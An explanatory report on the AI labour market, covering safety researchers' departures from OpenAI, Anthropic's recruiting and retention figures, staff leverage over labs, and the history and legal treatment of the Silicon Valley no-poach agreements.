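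Meta doubled its offer to Deitke to $250 million because he had turned down the first one, and nothing suggests that its view of the future had changed in between. The amount therefore partly reflects how much he wanted to stay at his start-up.

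## Whether departures from OpenAI moved people from safety to capabilities work

OpenAI is a good place to look for people leaving safety work, because it set up several well-known safety teams and most of their leaders later left those teams. Meta's hiring of Matt Deitke on a $250 million package is a less useful example, because he wasn't doing safety work at the time.

### From Anthropic's founding to the Superalignment team

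The first big departure began in December 2020, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic the next year. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that they left because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. But many of them had worked on capabilities. Amodei had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Tom Brown had been a lead engineer on GPT-3. Others, such as Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, were closer to safety. At Anthropic the group did a lot of safety research and also trained Claude, a competitor to ChatGPT. The departure probably increased the total amount of safety research, but it also added another frontier lab to the race.

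In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to find out how to align AI systems much smarter than humans, which means making them act as people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by the time of the announcement.

That promise covered only the compute OpenAI already had, so the team's share would shrink as the company acquired more. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in 2023 and set aside 20,000 for the team. If its total doubled every year, it would have 800,000 by the start of the fourth year, and the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5%. Lazzaro's colleague Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team never got the resources OpenAI had promised.

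Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Other safety leaders changed jobs in the next six months.

| Person | Safety role at OpenAI | Change of job | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Alignment research at Anthropic |
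| Aleksander Madry | Led Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | July 2024 | Research on reasoning at OpenAI |
| John Schulman | Led alignment research after Leike | August 2024 | Alignment research at Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | Advised on readiness for advanced AI | October 2024 | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | Led Safety Systems | November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab, then OpenAI |

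Among less senior members of the Superalignment team, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner went to Anthropic, as Leike had, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April 2024, started an investment fund. Most of the people whose next jobs are public seem to have stayed in safety or policy, at least at first. But researchers who moved quietly to a product team would be much harder to notice, so this list probably understates how many people left safety work.

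Madry is the simplest example of a safety leader moving to capabilities work, and he was reassigned within OpenAI rather than hired by a rival. Sam Altman said he would be working on a new and very important research project.

### Leike, Schulman and Weng

Leike's work hardly changed when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. When he resigned, he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get compute. Two weeks later he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same mission. His new team would work on scalable oversight, which means helping people check AI output that is too long or difficult for them to check unaided; work on weak-to-strong generalization, which means training a strong model with the imperfect judgements of a weaker one; and try to automate alignment research. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost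 identical to his old one.

A safety researcher who moves between labs can make the lab they leave more dangerous without reducing the world's total safety effort. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, the field kept a leading safety researcher, and he may even have got more done afterwards if Anthropic gave him the compute that OpenAI hadn't. But OpenAI was training some of the most capable models in the world, and it had fewer people left who could insist on caution.

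Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, worked on both capabilities and alignment. He was best known for his work on reinforcement learning and helped lead the development of ChatGPT. He took charge of OpenAI's alignment research after Leike resigned. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Unlike Leike, he said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

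Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. In February 2025 he helped found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, Weng and three others, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. He was still its chief scientist in July 2026 (Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). The company sells a service for training and adapting large models and has trained its own large model, Inkling. It also says it wants to improve safety by learning from how people use its products, but most of what it has released is capabilities work. A count of departures that stopped in late 2024 would therefore have included Schulman as a gain for safety.

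Weng started in capabilities work at OpenAI, which she joined around 2018. She worked on Dactyl, a robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube. From 2021 she led applied research, which included tools for detecting harmful content, and after the release of GPT-4 she combined the company's product safety work in a team called Safety Systems. OpenAI promoted her to vice president of research and safety in August 2024. She left three months later, saying that after almost seven years it was time to explore something new. 虎嗅网's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) noted that she did not blame a safety dispute or commercial pressure.

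In July 2026 she resigned from Thinking Machines because of her health. In her farewell letter she wrote that she had been ill more often over the past seven months than at any other time in her life. She said she still loved AI but wanted a job with clearer limits, and not as a co-founder. The Information then reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

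OpenAI confirmed the move to TechCrunch and Business Insider within about a day of her leaving. According to 虎嗅网, the company said that she would lead a senior team supporting internal research, including recursive self-improvement. Some outlets went further, reporting that she would be in charge of OpenAI's research on recursive self-improvement. In her letter, she explained why she was leaving Thinking Machines but not what she would do next, so OpenAI's description is the best available. It confirms that she leads a team whose work includes recursive self-improvement, but not that the team works only on that.

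In *She left the AI race over her health*, The Next Web doubted that this job would be calmer, though she no longer has to raise money or run a company. Her interests had shifted before OpenAI hired her. She published a long post on how models reason in 2025, and another on July 4, 2026 about the tools and workflows that could help AI systems improve their own research. OpenAI seems to have hired her for something she already wanted to do. If she moved from safety to capabilities, she did so when she left for Thinking Machines in 2024, or gradually after that.

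### Work that is both safety and capabilities

Whether Schulman and Weng left safety work at all depends on what counts as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why that is hard to define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) because people often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to a backflip. About 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip.

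OpenAI later applied the method to language models in three steps. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people rank several answers from the model, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings. If two answers have scores a and b, the reward model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

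P = 1 / (1 + e^(b−a))

When the first score is 1 point higher, the probability is 73%, and when the first score is 3 points higher, the probability is 95%. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much, since it might otherwise produce odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

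*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which Schulman and Leike co-wrote, reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training a full-sized model this way took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method. Safety researchers had developed the technique to make AI do what people want, and it also made AI much more valuable commercially.

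People disagree about how much this sped up the race. Critics say that RLHF brought forward the chatbot boom and the investment that now pays for much larger models. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work and so had a stake in the answer, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the effect was small, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would soon have found other ways to fix their models' obvious faults. He is probably right that somebody would have made chatbots useful fairly soon, but even a delay of several months would have mattered to people trying to prepare.

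Research on automating AI research is even harder to classify. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research and then run many copies of it. OpenAI now wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Leike appears to have stayed in safety and Weng to have left it, but both joined teams that help AI do research.

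The projects differ in what they ask the AI to study. A system that designs experiments can look for signs that a model is deceiving its users, or for ways to train the next model more cheaply. The second use may grow faster because the system can measure for itself whether a training method is cheaper, whereas a test may find no deception either because the model is honest or because the test is bad. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. If OpenAI published how much of that effort went to safety, outsiders could judge its argument better.

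OpenAI's management structure doesn't separate safety from capabilities work either. OpenAI made Mark Chen responsible for advancing both when it promoted him to chief research officer (OpenAI, 2025). This could protect safety work, because the person who allocates chips is responsible for it, or weaken it, because he also has to deliver the next model.

One workable test counts a project as safety work if a lab would still fund it even if it made the models no more useful. Research on detecting deception mostly passes. RLHF passed in 2017, when researchers used it to train simulated robots, but by 2022 OpenAI would have wanted it for commercial reasons alone. By this standard, a person can move from safety to capabilities without changing jobs, as their work becomes valuable to customers.

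### What anyone has counted

Researchers can leave safety work by joining another company or by changing roles inside their own. Safety work can also end up short of people without anyone leaving it, if newcomers choose capabilities work for their first job.

Moves between companies are the easiest to count because people list their employers online. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported findings from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that engineers were eight times as likely to go from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and that OpenAI had kept 67% of the people it hired over the previous two years. These figures don't separate safety researchers from other employees or show how many people moved.

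The evidence on role changes inside a lab is limited to isolated cases, such as Madry's, and a few headcounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and that only about 16 remained. Yet when Weng left that November, she wrote that Safety Systems had grown from nothing to more than 80 people.

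Both numbers could be right. Safety Systems included people who moderated content and tested products before release, while Kokotajlo counted people who worried about much more powerful systems. OpenAI may well have been adding staff to make ChatGPT safer while losing people who were preparing for those later systems. But Kokotajlo's figure is an informal estimate by a critic who had already resigned, and it doesn't show how many of the people who left this work went into capabilities.

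The first jobs of newcomers may matter most, but nobody seems to have measured them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety. In one year, ten switch from safety to capabilities and four switch the other way, a net loss of six. The lab also hires 300 newcomers. Putting 10% of them into safety would add 30 people, while putting in 5% would add only 15. That difference of 15 is more than twice the net loss from switching. At the 5% rate, the number of safety researchers rises from 100 to 109 over the year, but their share of all researchers falls from 10% to 8.4%.

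Across the field, capabilities research quite likely grew faster than safety research, which could have happened even if no safety researchers had changed fields. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. OpenAI alone grew from fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 to roughly 4,000 in 2025, though most of those employees aren't researchers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

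### Whether higher offers caused the moves

A lab can usually estimate what capabilities work is worth, because a better training method cuts its compute bill. A safety researcher who finds a reason to delay a release costs the lab money in the short run. Labs that set pay mainly by commercial value should therefore be willing to pay more for capabilities researchers. Many safety researchers could take those jobs, because someone who has trained reward models already knows much of what a reasoning team needs. The pay gap is wider for people at nonprofits or in government, who earn far less.

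Compute and status can both draw researchers from safety to capabilities work. A researcher who struggles to get chips, as Leike's team did, might reasonably prefer a project that gets them. An executive recruiter told Axios that researchers move partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world", and leading work on the next big model probably satisfies that ego better than finding the model's faults.

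The careers of three people who left OpenAI give only limited support to the argument that higher offers draw researchers out of safety work. Leike objected to the company's priorities and took another safety job. Schulman turned to alignment at the height of his reputation as a builder of ChatGPT, when he could surely have had a lucrative capabilities job almost anywhere. Weng left soon after a promotion. She later returned after an illness, and nobody has reported what OpenAI offered her. The three may have had financial motives they didn't mention, since people rarely say they are leaving for money, but there is no direct evidence that any of them left safety work for a higher offer.

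Labs also compete for people who care about safety. Anthropic recruited Leike and then Schulman within three months. Nolan cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra equity, to keep staff from joining Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence. That company presents itself as devoted to safety, but it also wants to build superintelligence, and both labs may have valued these staff for their capabilities work.

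Most safety researchers who left OpenAI went to places where they could keep doing safety work. Among the leaders, Madry, Schulman and Weng ended up mainly on capabilities, but one was reassigned and two left to start a company. High pay could still be drawing people away from safety before they join a safety team. A new graduate with offers from an alignment team and a pretraining team may take the second because it pays much more, and a count of departures would not include that choice. Measuring this effect would require knowing which offers graduates turned down as well as which they accepted, and only the labs and the graduates have that information.

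## Whether Anthropic's recruiting success rewards caution

Competition for researchers could also help safety. If the best researchers prefer careful labs, a lab that cuts corners will lose them to its rivals, which gives labs a reason to be cautious. Anthropic is the obvious test case. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, Jan Leike later joined them for similar reasons, and it now seems to recruit more successfully than any other frontier lab.

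### How well Anthropic recruits

The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which published them in May of that year. Besides the eight-to-one ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic, it found that engineers were nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also estimated how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI staff separately.

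SignalFire took its retention data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. The sample for Anthropic was also small. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the retention rates cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. In a group of 85, Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to fewer than two people. Its lead over OpenAI amounts to about eleven, which is harder to attribute to chance.

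The eight-to-one ratio may partly reflect the difference in size between the two companies. By late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. If SignalFire counted moves without adjusting for company size, an OpenAI engineer was only about three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

Anthropic also does better in newer figures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki's hiring ratios below are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

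| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Researchers and engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 | 3 |
| Yearly growth in these staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | – |

A fast-growing lab has a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff are just as likely to leave as anyone else's. If a lab grows by g over a year and loses d, both as shares of its staff at the start, the ratio is (g + d)/d. Anthropic's figures imply that about 7% of its staff left in a year, and OpenAI's imply about 21%. If OpenAI had also lost only 7%, its ratio would have been about 14. Faster growth therefore explains roughly half of the gap between Anthropic's ratio of 22 and OpenAI's 5.7, and better retention explains the rest. This estimate is crude because it applies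 average growth since 2022 to a single year.

A second set of SignalFire figures shows a much smaller lead. In August 2025 Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to OODA Loop. But if Anthropic was growing as fast as Zeki estimated, a ratio of 2.68 would mean it was losing about 90% of its staff every year. That contradicts SignalFire's own retention rate, so SignalFire probably measured something different. Anthropic comes first on all these measures, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

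### Why researchers choose Anthropic

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work, a culture that welcomes unconventional people, and the popularity of its Claude models with developers. It didn't mention safety. These reasons are SignalFire's own interpretation, because its data recorded only where people worked.

Most of the people in SignalFire's retention figures joined Anthropic before it released Claude to the public in March 2023, so they can't have come for a successful product. At the time, the company was known mainly for its founders and their concern about safety. Those early recruits are the best evidence that caution attracts researchers, although some may have come to work with former colleagues instead.

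By 2026 Anthropic could offer much more. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, it was aiming for a stock market value of $2 trillion, up from $170 billion a year earlier. This increase changes how to interpret a much-quoted claim that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in August 2025. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, reported him saying that many of his employees were turning down Meta's offers and that he wouldn't match them. At a value of $2 trillion, $9 million of Anthropic shares held at that time would be worth about $106 million, before allowing for any new shares the company issued. Staying was therefore a sacrifice only for employees who didn't expect the shares to rise so much.

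Researchers leaving DeepMind offer another test, because they could choose among several labs. In the year to August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If caution were the main attraction, Meta should have done much worse. The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan talked about cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Nolan also reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research.

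Anthropic's two most famous recruits of 2026 didn't cite safety as a reason for joining. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined in May. He wrote that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he wanted to get back to research. John Jumper, who left DeepMind in June, gave no public reason. Kahn (2026), who had interviewed Jumper many times, wrote in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that he thought Jumper would have moved only for a better scientific opportunity. Anthropic was planning more work in biology, while DeepMind seemed to care less about science than it once had. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, soon followed him, so part of Anthropic's appeal may now be the people it has already hired.

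Safety may have mattered to the researchers Anthropic recruited. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly, along with pay, compute and the lab's chances of leading the field. But researchers disagree about which leaders are responsible.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. It cited competition and a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2026). If researchers strongly rewarded caution, this should have hurt Anthropic's recruiting, but Karpathy and Jumper joined within the next four months. Researchers may still have considered Anthropic the most careful of the leading labs. In that case, they reward a lab for being more careful than its rivals, so Anthropic can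 become less cautious when its rivals do and still attract them.

### Mission and money

Amodei seems to have become less sure why people join Anthropic. In March 2026 he credited the company's mission for its success in keeping staff, according to AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits 'Mission' for Staff Retention*. By August, Axios had reported that he had expressed concern about new people joining for the money. The report relied on one anonymous source, but it is consistent with what had happened to the shares.

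Anthropic uses a culture interview to try to find out whether applicants would put safety ahead of financial gain. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another wrote online that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

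Candidates can easily give the right answer in an interview, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Suppose half the applicants care mostly about the mission, and everyone in that half answers well. If 80% of the other half have learned to answer well too, mission-driven people make up only 56% of those who pass, compared with 50% of applicants. Asking recruits to accept lower pay would be a better test, but Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, before shares.

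### How caution could pay

A reputation for caution could save a lab money if researchers accepted less pay to work there. Scientists seem to accept about 20% less in return for freedom to publish, as noted earlier, but nobody appears to have measured a similar discount for safety. If a lab with 1,000 researchers who cost $2 million a year each could pay them 10% less because of its reputation, it would save $200 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the saving would equal slightly more than one day of revenue. Delaying an important model by a month would cancel the saving if it reduced that month's sales by even 4%.

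Caution would help a lab far more if it attracted researchers whose ideas put the lab months ahead. It might also attract customers. Anthropic lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but Claude then became the most downloaded app in the US app stores. Axios noted that nobody can yet tell whether such decisions cost the company money overall.

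Hiring can also spread safety research to other labs. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that some recruits came to Anthropic for its work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. He encouraged them to tell the labs they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and by his account those labs soon had interpretability teams too. Researchers' preferences could plausibly improve safety elsewhere this way, but this works better for getting a rich lab to start a research team, which costs it little, than for getting it to delay a profitable model.

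### Whether a reputation for safety speeds up the race

If caution helps a lab mainly by attracting researchers who put it ahead, then caution also speeds up the lab's AI development. Critics of Anthropic object that its reputation for caution attracts strong researchers who would hesitate to work for a less careful company, and that many of them end up building more capable AI. These researchers may have good intentions, but their work still improves the models, and rivals have to keep up.

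Karpathy's job, which is capabilities work, illustrates the second half of this objection. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team and is helping to launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had been working mainly on education, so Anthropic also added a researcher to the field instead of taking one from a rival. But there is no evidence that its safety reputation persuaded him to come. Jumper was already at a frontier lab, so his move probably made less difference to the field's total effort.

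Some researchers who are very worried about AI still choose to work at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, said commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead. Both do safety work, so they aren't examples of worried researchers ending up in capabilities work.

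Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it's better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and that a leading lab can influence the rest of the industry. There is some evidence of that influence. Anthropic published its first policy tying safety measures to a model's capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked labs for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit.

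Rivals also influence Anthropic, since competition was one of its reasons for dropping its promise to stop training. Mowshowitz interpreted its stock market listing documents as laying out a plan built around recursive self-improvement and warning that the business will lose to rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's reply to the objection is most convincing for recruits who would otherwise do the same work at a less careful lab, but the objection seems stronger for people who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier research.

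### What staff can achieve by threatening to leave

Researchers have more leverage over their employer when another company is ready to hire them. A lab can replace one researcher, but if most of its staff leave together, it loses the people who know how its models work. Staff can also protest without leaving, as more than 1,300 lab employees did when they signed a letter warning that AI development could advance faster than people can control it. Such protests are harder to ignore when the employees have other job offers.

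OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023. The board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

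OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had plenty of chips and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and would have fallen through if the company collapsed. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board control so that the board could put the company's mission ahead of profit, but the staff's freedom to leave defeated that safeguard. However, because the directors didn't say they had removed Altman over safety, many employees may have thought they were correcting a badly handled dismissal rather than opposing caution.

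In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

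Former staff could then warn the public about OpenAI's models with less risk to their savings. Kokotajlo had leverage because he was willing to give up the money and was free to speak after leaving. OpenAI had also just lost Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and a threat to take back shares would have made recruiting harder. But no large group threatened to leave over the terms, and bad publicity or the risk of lawsuits might have been enough to make OpenAI change them.

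The power to leave therefore helps safety only when staff want to use it for that purpose. Besides being able to leave, Anthropic staff other than the founders will receive special shares that have no financial value but carry votes on certain limited matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that will choose most of the company's directors. If Amodei is right that more recruits now come for the money, the trust may find it harder to insist on an expensive safety measure.

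## The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements and US law

Staff can only threaten to leave if another company will hire them. Between 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and others secretly promised not to recruit one another's employees, which made outside offers rarer. A hiring truce between AI labs would probably look similar, and the legal cases over the earlier agreements show how US officials and courts might treat it.

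### How the agreements worked

The agreements mostly banned cold calling, which means approaching people at another company who haven't applied for a job. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion* (2025), tech companies thought these people were better than the ones who applied, but offers to them often started bidding wars that raised pay more widely.

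The earliest known no-poach agreement was between Lucasfilm and Pixar, which was Lucasfilm's computer graphics division until Steve Jobs bought and renamed it in 1986. The two companies agreed not to cold call each other's staff, to notify each other before making an offer to an applicant from the other company, and not to bid against each other. George Lucas said his company didn't have the profit margins for a bidding war, as Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025) recounts.

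Jobs later extended the idea to Apple and its neighbours. Many of the emails came out in a lawsuit by employees, *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, and the judge went through them in detail (Koh, 2014). When Jobs heard that Google was recruiting from the team behind Apple's web browser, he told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring even one of them "means war". Brin told his colleagues to make no new offers to Apple staff for the time being, and Apple put Google on its own "hands-off" list. Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, at first wanted to put only senior employees off limits to recruiters. Jobs replied that he would tell Apple's recruiters they could approach everyone else at Adobe. Chizen gave in, and Adobe's recruiters received new instructions the next day.

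Executives enforced these promises by emailing one another. In 2007 a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee, and Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Google fired the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs forwarded the news to Apple's human resources department with a smiley face. When Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, complained that he was losing people, Schmidt promised to fire any recruiter who had called Intel.

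The companies sometimes went well beyond banning cold calls. In 2006 Google gave up plans for an engineering centre in Paris because Jobs didn't want it to hire four engineers, three of whom had already left Apple.

The executives knew they were taking a legal risk. Schmidt wrote in an email that he preferred to tell competitors about Google's do-not-call list orally, because he didn't want to create "a paper trail over which we can be sued later". The chief executive of Palm, which made mobile devices, refused Jobs's no-poach proposal and told him it was probably illegal. Jobs responded by threatening a patent lawsuit.

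Facebook also refused a no-poach agreement in 2008 and kept hiring Google's engineers. In 2010 Google raised the base pay of all its salaried staff by 10%. A pact between some employers evidently does little to hold down pay if another rich employer outside it wants the same people.

The pacts spread partly through people who had roles at several companies. Bill Campbell chaired Intuit, sat on Apple's board and advised Google. According to NBER, Alejandro Herrera-Caicedo, Jessica Jeffers and Elena Prager studied 43 colluding companies and found that once two companies shared a senior executive or director, their chance of making a no-poach agreement rose by 11 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%.

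### How the cases ended

The Justice Department began investigating in 2009. In September 2010 it sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over five agreements, and settled with them the same day. The terms barred the companies for five years from any agreement that stopped them competing for employees, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*. The companies paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Google said that it had dropped its policy in late 2009 and that there was no evidence the policy had affected wages, eWeek reported. California joined a similar case about eBay and Intuit, which ended with another five-year ban and $3.75 million in damages, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *Worker Mobility in Silicon Valley*.

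The employees' class action, which also named Lucasfilm as a defendant, cost the companies much more. The employees' expert, the economist Edward Leamer, estimated the lost pay at $3.05 billion. Antitrust law triples damages automatically, so a jury verdict could have cost the companies more than $9 billion. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled in 2013 for $20 million. In April 2014, a month before the scheduled trial, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $324.5 million.

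Michael Devine, one of the four named plaintiffs, objected to the deal his own side's lawyers had made, and Koh rejected it. She reasoned that the three smaller defendants had settled for $20 million, though they accounted for 5% of the employees' total pay. At the same rate, the four companies that accounted for the other 95% owed at least $380 million. They arguably owed more, because the employees' case had become stronger since the first settlements. Koh acknowledged that a trial was risky, since the companies planned to call six economists and jurors might not sympathize with well-paid engineers.

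The four companies then raised their offer to $415 million, and Koh gave final approval in September 2015 (Fortune, 2015). The total of $435 million was about 14% of Leamer's estimate before tripling. More than 64,000 workers received an average of $5,770, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s fight with Apple is really about Silicon Valley’s war for talent*.

### How much pay the workers lost

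Some commentators doubted that the agreements had held pay down much. Marginal Revolution's *The Silicon Valley wage suppression conspiracy* (2014) pointed out that pay in the industry was high and rising, and that employer cartels usually collapse when a member breaks the agreement. Lenard's *Antitrust and High-Tech* argued that the effect was probably small because employees could still apply for jobs at the other companies.

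Later research suggests a moderate effect. In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, the economist Matthew Gibson (2024) estimated that the agreements cut salaries by 5.6%. He used salaries that workers reported to the website Glassdoor between 2007 and 2018 to compare eight colluding companies with others in the same industries, before and after the agreements ended, allowing for differences between jobs. In an earlier version, Gibson (2021) found that the pay gap had closed by 2012 and that stock bonuses were about 40% lower while the agreements lasted, though he had much less data on bonuses.

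To turn the percentage into dollars, Gibson used Leamer's figure of $52 billion for the affected workers' actual earnings. With a cut of 5.6%, the loss is

52 / (1 − 0.056) − 52 ≈ $3.1 billion

The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* gives the same total loss, about $28,000 per worker over five years. Gibson's and Leamer's estimates of the loss are nearly the same, but they aren't fully independent because both used the same payroll data.

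Gibson's data begin two years after most of the agreements did, so he couldn't see what the companies paid beforehand. Google's 10% raise was a response to Facebook, but his method would count some of it as an effect of the agreements ending, which would make his estimate too high. Microsoft, one of the main companies in his comparison group, had reportedly made no-poach agreements too. If those held down Microsoft's pay, his estimate is too low.

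The legal scholars Posner and Zheng (2025) use court records to give a wider history in *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy*. They count more than forty companies over three decades and give a figure of $3.1 billion in lost wages. If that figure comes from Gibson or Leamer, it covers only a few of those companies over five years, and the full loss was larger. Posner and Zheng also observe that the cartel kept absorbing new companies instead of breaking down, which is good evidence against the argument that such agreements soon collapse.

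### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show that at least two independent companies made an agreement. The agreement doesn't have to be signed, and Otellini described his with Schmidt as a handshake. But similar behaviour alone isn't enough. If two labs both stopped recruiting from each other, a court would look for emails or calls in which one asked for a promise and the other gave it, or for conduct that would make no business sense for a lab acting alone.

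Keeping a no-poach agreement unwritten can prolong the legal risk. Antitrust plaintiffs normally have four years to sue. According to the law firm WSGR, a federal appeals court in 2025 revived a suit by naval engineers who had missed that deadline, because they alleged that their employers had hidden an unwritten no-poach agreement.

Courts then use one of two tests. Under the per se rule, proving that the agreement existed is enough to show it was illegal, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did little harm or had good effects. Courts reserve this rule for agreements that almost always harm competition, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. The Justice Department argues that the rule covers bare no-poach agreements because they divide up workers just as other agreements divide up customers.

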